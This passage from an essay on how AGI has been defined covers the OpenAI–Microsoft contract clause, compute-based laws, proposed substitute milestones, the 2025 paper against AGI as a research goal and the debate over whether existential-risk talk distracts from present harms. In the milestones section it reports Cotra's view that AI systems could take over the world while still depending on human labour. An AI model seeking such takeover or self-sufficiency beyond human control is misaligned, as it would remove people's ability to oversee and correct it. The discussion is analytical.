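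As a test of intelligence, the $100 billion profit threshold could produce both false positives and false negatives. Google's search advertising has earned far more than that, and nobody thinks it is AGI. But a system that could do any job might earn very little if several rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. The threshold was also less exact than it looks, because it reportedly depended on the *ability* to generate the profits. A system might have that ability years before it earned the money, so somebody would have had to forecast its sales.

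### An expert panel

By 2025 the companies were arguing openly about how close AGI was. The Decoder reports that Altman suggested it was within sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Each man's opinion suited his company's position in the negotiations. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith, and that Microsoft could challenge the declaration only through a long court case.

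The new agreement of October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, the company could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access would end after 2030 in any case.

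OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft stood to lose, though Microsoft's new stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI brought their interests slightly closer. For every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income, but its stake would be worth up to 27 cents more.

Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. This removed the main reason for the clause, which in 2019 was supposed to keep AGI out of a commercial licence. The panel's verdict would now mostly affect payments and exclusivity. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, thought that Microsoft had, at least on the surface, won substantial concessions. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI on its own, which the old contract had reportedly restricted.

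A panel was clearly better than letting OpenAI judge its own work. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI, though they may have had criteria they didn't publish. A more basic weakness was that the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI would choose the timing.

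In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it hadn't changed. The statement didn't give the definition, and the 2019 contract doesn't establish what it was by 2026, because the companies had reportedly adopted a different test in 2023.

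### Dates and a cap

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that almost certainly removed the trigger. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Field came to the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*.

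OpenAI didn't publish the size of the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) cites a report from The Information that it is $38 billion. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so it would reach the cap after paying on $190 billion of revenue, a point an accountant can verify. The cap resembles the $100 billion threshold in that it ends Microsoft's claim at a fixed sum of money, but it doesn't require anyone to treat that sum as a measure of intelligence.

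OpenAI can now sell all its products through Amazon and Google, and the total it owes Microsoft is capped. A declaration of AGI can no longer stop those payments, and Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. But the 2019 clause was meant to limit Microsoft's access to AGI, and Microsoft's licence will now run through 2032 however powerful OpenAI's models become.

### Why the clause disappeared

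One possible explanation for the clause's failure is that AGI is too vague a concept to write into a contract. The companies never kept one test for long, and people who knew the field well disagreed about how to apply the original one. Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. A panel would have faced the same disagreement, with billions of dollars at stake.

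The timing suggests a commercial explanation rather than a discovery that AGI was incoherent. In February the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, and in April they abandoned both. OpenAI had made a $50 billion cloud agreement with Amazon, and Microsoft was reportedly considering suing OpenAI and Amazon because it thought the deal infringed its exclusive rights (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters notes that a cap on its payments could help its pitch to investors.

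An exact definition wouldn't have prevented this. If the contract had defined AGI as a score of 100% on the test that Hendrycks and his co-authors published in 2025, OpenAI would still have wanted to sell through Amazon, and Microsoft would still have disliked a contract under which its income could stop as soon as a model reached that score.

Vague terms can also work in contracts. Companies often promise to make "reasonable efforts", and a court decides what is reasonable if they disagree. When Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, his lawyers used the AGI clause to argue that GPT-4 might already be AGI. Siegler thought this could leave a jury to define the term. But by the time the dispute reached trial in 2026, it was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports. They found for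 OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Commercial pressure therefore better explains why the clause ended when it did. The clause's vagueness probably contributed, because neither company could put a value on payments that might stop at an unknown date for disputed reasons. OpenAI described the new terms as offering "certainty". The history is strong evidence that the charter's definition was too loose for so much money to depend on it, especially when the company that would benefit was the one to declare that AGI had arrived. It is weak evidence that the concept of AGI is incoherent.

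### Laws that count computing power

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by regulating AI models without asking whether any of them is AGI. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can qualify without matching humans at any of these tasks. The European Commission's guidelines add a rough threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations used to train the model.

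The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as original training. Developers of such models must publish certain information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

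Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290. A company can estimate how many operations a training run will take before starting it, but can't know in advance whether the resulting model will outperform humans at most work.

The disadvantage is that computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a new model can match an older one with much less computing power. A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. Astra, for example, got very different scores with two harnesses.

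Both laws allow for some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But neither law has a further threshold for machines that match or surpass people. A model trained with 1,000 times the European threshold is in the same legal category as one just above it. That is fine for a law about testing and reporting, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI decide when a technology had become too powerful to license.

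### Milestones instead of AGI

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, when it had the power to declare AGI. In a 2026 essay, she argues that people should stop using the term, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the term was useful for indicating a general direction, and the differences between definitions hardly mattered. They might never have mattered if AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities developed unevenly. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people discussing AGI may be thinking of completely different machines.

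Toner suggests that people who expect AGI to transform the world should name the development they have in mind and say why it would matter:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress accelerate sharply.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that can sustain itself without humans, and could therefore dispense with them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

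Toner recommends that people who only mean that AI still has a long way to go say just that, or use the term "superintelligence". She admits that this term is also vague, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing. If Toner is right about what happened to the term "AGI", the same will probably happen to "superintelligence" as AI approaches it.

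Her list is an improvement, because people worried about unemployment and people worried about extinction no longer have to argue over the same word. But some items on it are no easier to recognise than AGI. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as humans" leaves open, as Astra's results did, which resources to count. A list also loses the idea that one system might do all these things at once, which is much of what people found important about AGI.

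OpenAI has its own substitute, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A more specific term doesn't help much if the company can decide afterwards what counts as meeting it.

Cotra has worked out the third item on Toner's list in more detail. She proposes watching for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need chips, power stations and factories, robots to maintain them, and the ability to mine raw materials, replace worn-out machinery and eventually invent new technology. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

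This is far more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and much harder to weaken. It is also directly relevant to the risk Cotra studies, because AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would destroy themselves too. It also exposes disagreements, since Cotra expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy.

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If humans still ran the power stations, a system clever enough to run them might not meet it. She considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantial disagreement with her. She also accepts that there would probably be an ambiguous period when nobody knew whether the few remaining human workers were essential.

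The milestone's main drawback is that it could come too late to serve as a warning. AI could replace most office workers long before it could run a quartz mine, and Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. She therefore says nobody should wait for a self-sufficient population before putting safeguards in place.

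## The 2025 proposal to stop treating AGI as the goal of AI research

Toner would drop the word "AGI" but still ask when particular kinds of advanced AI will arrive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the idea of AGI as a "north-star goal", a single distant goal that gives a whole field its direction. The paper has 16 authors, from universities, non-profits and companies including Google, and appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view and reports no experiments. It deliberately does not define AGI, but it lists 19 definitions and related ideas that others have proposed since 1976.

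Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the pursuit of AGI aggravates six problems, which they call traps, but not that it created them. Blili-Hamelin said in Hendrix's interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025) that every problem in the paper's section on bad science "exists independently of AGI". In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), co-author Salvaggio concedes the same about the trap called the goal lottery. The case against AGI as a goal therefore depends on how much worse it makes these problems. If any fashionable goal would do the same damage, dropping AGI would not help once another took its place.

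### Traps that any fashionable goal would set

A field falls into the "goal lottery" when it adopts a goal because of money, luck or circumstances rather than on the goal's merits. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", the researcher Sara Hooker's explanation that deep learning took off in the 2010s because chips that suited it happened to be available. One of the paper's examples is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Another is the race for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and prestige even when they are poor predictors of how a model will perform in real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical even of Chollet's ARC tests, because heavy media coverage makes them another score to chase.

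Their historical example supports their case less well. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. A typical expert system did one job, such as diagnosing infections or working out which parts a customer's computer needed. The field therefore went astray while pursuing a fashionable goal that was specific and practical. This is a good argument for backing several approaches at once, but not for preferring narrow goals to broad ones.

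The trap called "Supercharging Bad Science" begins with a goal so vague that no result could count against it. Researchers then measure something convenient and name it after a human ability. In the paper's example, a team built a model that could link objects in a picture with their wider visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination". Researchers also treat a working product as proof of a theory. Salvaggio compares this to a bridge. If it bears the weight, the engineers have succeeded, but they haven't shown that bridges understand gravity. Researchers also present chance findings as if they had set out to test them.

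The goal of AGI probably did encourage the claim about imagination, since the team presented its model as a step towards AGI. But psychology and nutrition research have produced many unreliable findings without any such goal. People who define AGI carefully can also be wrong, as the ARC Prize Foundation was about how many moves machines would need, but errors like that are normal in a healthy science. Most of the harm here comes from vagueness, which a good definition can fix.

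"Normalized Exclusion" means leaving out people and disciplines whose knowledge would lead to better goals and products. The paper's starkest example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported this in 2015, and companies still hadn't properly fixed it more than eight years later. This was a shameful failure, but a company could make the same mistake without pursuing AGI, because labelling photographs is a narrow task.

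Other parts of this trap have more to do with AGI. Companies pursue it mainly by training very large models, which most universities can't afford to do, so a few companies choose the direction of research. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix that developers who think of a system as general may see no need to involve experts in medicine or mathematics, because the system supposedly covers those subjects already. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have had little say, even though most people who want AGI expect it to transform work. These complaints are reasonable, but the remedy is to consult the people a system will affect, and that is just as necessary for a narrow system that screens job applicants.

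### Traps that have more to do with AGI

People under an "Illusion of Consensus" use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. Salvaggio's example is a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. Their description then changed to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and they seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would meet that last description.

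Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that arguments over contested ideas such as privacy and fairness have been useful, because the people arguing know that they disagree and can adapt the ideas to new circumstances. But politicians and investors who talk about AGI may not notice that they mean different things by it. When Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank told President Trump in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term, the two men could easily have had different machines in mind. This trap is worse for AGI than for most research goals. But the paper acknowledges that DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme avoids it by setting out the disagreements, so people can avoid the trap without giving up AGI as a goal.

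"Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, whose rankings depend on somebody's choice of reference machine even though it looks like pure mathematics.

Specific goals involve values too. A team building software to find tumours in scans must decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra tumour found. Doctors and patients can easily understand and argue about that choice, but few would have an opinion on a reference machine. AGI makes values harder to see, so the paper's argument about this trap largely holds.

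The most distinctive trap is "Generality Debt", in which developers who rely on a system being general can put off deciding what it is for and which kinds of breadth it needs. It resembles "technical debt", programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. The paper distinguishes eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether it can handle data that wasn't in its training set. A system can be general in one of these ways and not in another, yet most papers that rely on the word don't define which kind is meant.

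The paper borrows an example of the drawbacks of this goal from the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has no standard conditions. Mitchell sees the same problem in the training data, which companies call general although it is an enormous mixture of newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats. Nobody has examined it closely enough to predict how the resulting model will behave. Salvaggio has a political worry, that people accept rising energy use now because they hope AGI will later provide a solution to the climate crisis.

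A tumour-detection system can't build up much of this debt, because its purpose is clear. The debt comes from offering one system for every purpose, so a company that had never mentioned AGI would face the same problem if it sold one chatbot to hospitals, schools and law firms. Even if researchers abandoned AGI as a goal, someone would still have to test the chatbot separately for each important use.

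### Specific goals, many goals and more people

The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms. They should pursue many goals in many ways, which could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different lines of research. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, workers who label training data, and anyone else the results affect.

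Pluralism in this sense allows some researchers to work on AGI while others work on hearing aids. It rules out making AGI the field's only goal, and it also counts against replacing AGI with any other single goal, such as the adaptability that LeCun and his co-authors propose.

If the field wants a unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people have disagreed about what benefits human beings for much longer. They answer that democratic procedures, with real accountability to the people affected, could settle what the goal means. That may be right, but it implies that a vague and contested goal can be useful if a fair process interprets it, and supporters of AGI could say the same about their goal.

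The paper considers the objection that AGI just needs a better definition. Its best reply is that no new definition can remove the word's cultural significance. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost everything, so people can project any hopes or fears onto AGI and use those hopes and fears to ask for money and power.

Later events support this reply. In March 2025 Mitchell predicted that organisations would soon declare that they had reached AGI, because of the money already invested in it. Eighteen months later Jensen Huang announced its arrival without defining it, although several careful definitions were available. But he would probably have made the announcement even if academic researchers had chosen a different goal. Mitchell advised policymakers to ask what a technology should be useful for, and what its makers must demonstrate to show that it is. That advice would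 have been more useful against Huang's claim.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Researchers' opinions from the time are available, but they are not as easy to interpret. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, combined the views of 24 experienced researchers with a survey that 475 people answered. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

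According to Salvaggio, 77% of respondents prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI", while the other 23% chose AGI. He also reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the AGI questions may have had far fewer than 475 answers. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the AGI percentages are based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

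Salvaggio reads too much into the 77% in taking it as apparent agreement that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. Almost everyone wants the risks of AI to be acceptable, including many people who are trying to build AGI, and respondents had to choose between two things they could reasonably want together. TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations develop it. These don't sound like the answers of people who thought AGI was a meaningless goal. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Teun van der Weij drew the safer conclusion that researchers did not agree on AGI as the primary goal.

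The doubts about scaling date from early 2025. TechSpot's article on the survey wrongly said that the performance of the best models had plateaued. Within 18 months OpenAI's models had gone from failing the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to nearly perfect scores on the harder games that followed. This doesn't quite refute the 76%, because besides making their models bigger, companies trained them to reason for longer and gave them better ways to keep notes. People can disagree about whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of 2025. "Unlikely" is also consistent with, say, a one-in-five chance.

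The question was still open a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review, called it "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". In May, *Position* (2026) argued that making a single model bigger brings diminishing returns, and that systems of AI agents are a more promising route to AGI. These researchers still organised their work around AGI, despite the disagreement over method.

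### AlphaFold and the mathematics of 2026

AlphaFold is the obvious evidence that specific goals are more productive. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and the organisers of an independent contest compared its predictions with unpublished structures. In 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

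AlphaFold is good evidence for pursuing specific projects, but DeepMind had chosen an unusually suitable problem, with a clear question, plenty of data and a fair test. Reducing loneliness and improving schools have none of these. DeepMind had also been pursuing AGI since it was founded, so AlphaFold shows that an organisation can have AGI as its goal and still carry out specific projects.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence for broader systems, although it isn't always clear how broad the systems were. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

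OpenAI describes its internal model as more capable than Astra, which suggests that this model is general-purpose too, since comparing a pure theorem prover with Astra in that way would be odd. But a model trained mainly for mathematics could also be "more capable" at the task in question. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge suspect that drafts of their own work, which they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the model. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians were right, part of the credit would belong to two specialists with a very specific goal.

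In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is impressive breadth within mathematics for one model with little guidance on each problem, but it doesn't show whether the model could also plan a holiday or draft a contract.

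If AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that alone would not be evidence for either side, because a system built only for mathematics and one built for everything could both have done it.

These results are hardly evidence against the paper's first recommendation, which is about goals, not tools. The Navier–Stokes problem is an extremely specific goal, since mathematicians had stated exactly what would count as a solution and a computer could check the proof. If OpenAI's model was indeed broad, a broad system achieved that narrow goal. The results are a better reply to Salvaggio, who asks why we don't design technologies for specific, narrower challenges instead of hoping for the right AGI. In mathematics, at least, using one model to work on thousands of problems seems to have been a very good use of resources.

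### What a vague goal is good for

The paper's own list of definitions includes a good argument for aiming at breadth. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson considered how machines might do most of the work people are paid to do. He argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each one. One practical advantage of general systems is that they can help with tasks too small to justify a dedicated tool. No company will develop software for one clerk's badly arranged spreadsheet or one tenant's foreign-language letter from a landlord, but a single language model can help with both. Companies that wanted AGI built many of these models, and the paper gives them little credit for it.

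A goal can also be vague and still bring people together. "Curing cancer" is vague, since cancer is hundreds of diseases and nobody has said exactly when it would count as cured. The goal has still attracted money and scientists for decades, while the progress came from projects with much narrower aims.

A similar example in AI is the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which Google researchers developed in 2017 while working mainly on machine translation. AlphaFold relies on a related technique. Work on a specific problem therefore led to the most general systems, which supports the paper's case for pursuing many goals at once.

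Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published their paper before the results of 2026, but they would probably answer that a proof about fluid flow shows that a model can do mathematics, not that society chose well in putting so much talent and computing power into that kind of model. Before joining Hugging Face, Mitchell worked at an assistive technology company, where the goal was to help people and had nothing to do with AGI. Salvaggio would rather see ambitious work on public health, climate and democracy.

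The 2025 proposal is right that no feat of AI can settle this dispute. But it criticises AGI research for making claims that no result could refute, so it should specify what result would count against its own. It offers a partial answer by pointing to well-established ways to test whether a technology meets the needs of patients, consumers and other users. Researchers could compare a general-purpose model with a tool built for a particular group and see which helps that group more. The result would probably vary between groups.

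Such a comparison would still leave out what else the money could have funded. The paper raises the possibility of sharing computing power more evenly, but most of that power belongs to companies whose investors paid for it in the hope of enormous profits. If AGI lost its appeal, those investors might put their money into advertising or property, and assistive technology might get none of it. Governments and universities have more freedom to follow the paper's advice. Testing whether talk of AGI also draws their attention away from harm that AI is already doing would require different evidence.

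## The 2023 pause letter: does talk of future AI distract from present harms?

The dispute over whether talk of future AI distracts from present harms became very public in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first 2,000 people to sign, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

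The letter raised both near-term and distant worries. It asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. Under its proposals, developers would spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Governments would set up regulators, require watermarks on synthetic media, and make someone liable for harm that AI causes.

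The letter's first citation was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously, which they called a dangerous ideology. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders to have a say.

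"None" was too strong, since the letter's proposals on liability and watermarks addressed present harms, and Gebru and her co-authors said they agreed with the one on watermarks. But the letter offered nothing to underpaid data workers or to artists whose work had gone into the training data. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also explained that the pause wouldn't cover systems already on the market. So even if every laboratory had complied, the systems hurting people in March 2023 could have stayed in use. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

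The two sets of demands were compatible, and a government could have adopted both. The quarrel was about which problems deserved the public's attention.

### From Mars to the "social contract"

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had made a related argument eight years earlier. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he had no idea how to work on it productively now. He was more worried about jobs. A year later he added that he didn't object to other people forming committees on killer robots, as long as he didn't have to join one (Fortune (2016)).

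At that point Ng argued only that the work was premature. By 2017 he also argued that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job losses, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). The Mars comparison fails if dangerous AI turns out to be close, but this second argument could still hold, because talk of a nearby danger can also distract people.

The Mars comparison is much less convincing now than when Ng made it. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people do. Eleven years later, companies were arguing about whether they had already built AGI. Those that say they have may be wrong, but it is hard to defend a forecast that human-level AI is centuries away.

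In June 2023 the journal Nature took up the distraction argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the editorial's argument that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) suggested that people might stop worrying about misinformation and invasions of privacy because these look trifling next to human annihilation.

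In their 2025 essay, Hanna and Bender were at least as concerned with the promise of AGI as with the threat. They called claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". One of their examples is the claim by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that we needn't worry about emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change.

That is a more convincing case of distraction than the pause letter, because the promised benefit is the excuse for the present harm. Someone who warns that AGI could kill everyone isn't asking us to tolerate pollution until it arrives. Hanna and Bender treat the promise and the warning as versions of one belief, but the two can have opposite effects on policy. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Hanna and Bender say the promise of AGI helped to motivate, would have blocked laws against present harms. Dario Amodei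 of Anthropic, who often warns about catastrophic risks, opposed it in The New York Times, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The ideologies behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, have tried to explain why so many rich and powerful people want AGI. Their 2024 paper traces the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper.

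"TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements, which Torres describes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and the first to organise were the Extropians of the 1990s. Singularitarians expect AI to start improving itself and rapidly surpass us. Cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the people who might live in the distant future.

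Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the early twentieth century, when some of them decided to try to transcend the human stock rather than merely perfect it. In their account, modern transhumanists adopted this aim, with genetic engineering and AI in place of selective breeding, and the other six movements share members, ideas and donors with transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports their claim that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements and that this has motivated much of the research on AGI. Gebru and Torres conclude that the movement to build AGI has inherited the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, and that its talk of "safety" helps companies evade accountability.

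But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation. Researchers now use correlation to show that algorithms discriminate, and few people would reject their results because of Galton's opinions. The acronym also oversimplifies the history. Torres credits Ben Goertzel with naming AGI, but Gubrud, who wanted nuclear disarmament, had already used the phrase in 1997.

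Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label can help outsiders notice what people who disagree about AI have in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, but both expect AI to transform the world and want humanity's descendants to settle the stars. Brennan objects, though, that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some also give money for malaria nets.

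Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts, not philosophy. AI deserves a great deal of attention if it might kill us all within 30 years, and less than climate change if it can't. This seems right. A substantial chance of losing the eight billion people alive now would alarm someone who had never heard of transhumanism, though some longtermists do also count trillions of unborn people.

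A genealogy can still be a reason to check for blind spots. If a small group with similar backgrounds decides which risks count, it may overlook risks that fall on other people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a version of this charge, that AI probably won't hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. That is a good reason to ask more people about their priorities, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

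### What the argument has to prove

Put as a series of steps, the distraction argument needs a different kind of evidence at each one.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Attention and money are limited, so more for future risks means less for present harms | Cases in which people, budgets or legislative time moved from one to the other |
| Future risks get more than their share | Figures for spending, research or laws, and some standard for a fair share |
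| AI companies gain from this | Signs that talk of extinction brings them investment or weaker rules |
| Present harms therefore go untreated | Reasons to think that somebody would otherwise have dealt with them |

The claim about companies gets the most publicity, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A distraction would leave present harms untreated whether companies profited or lost by it. Profit also wouldn't show that the danger was imaginary, since firms that sell burglar alarms profit from a real danger.

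A 2023 article in The Conversation argued that AI companies have commercial incentives to manufacture fear. The argument has some merit, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, but it is hard to prove. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which isn't neutral, but their point about ChatGPT is strong. Fear has also led to some rules that companies might have preferred to avoid, such as California's SB 53.

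The last step of the argument doesn't fit the dates. Companies spent years failing to fix the image software that mislabelled Black people, and most of those years came before the pause letter. A Dutch system for scoring benefit recipients had also done its damage by then. Talk of extinction can't have distracted the people responsible. Indifference, cost and the victims' lack of power are more likely explanations, and all of them would remain if nobody mentioned extinction again.

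### Three experiments on public worry

The claim that people have a limited capacity for worry is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

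Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate problems such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between the groups. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

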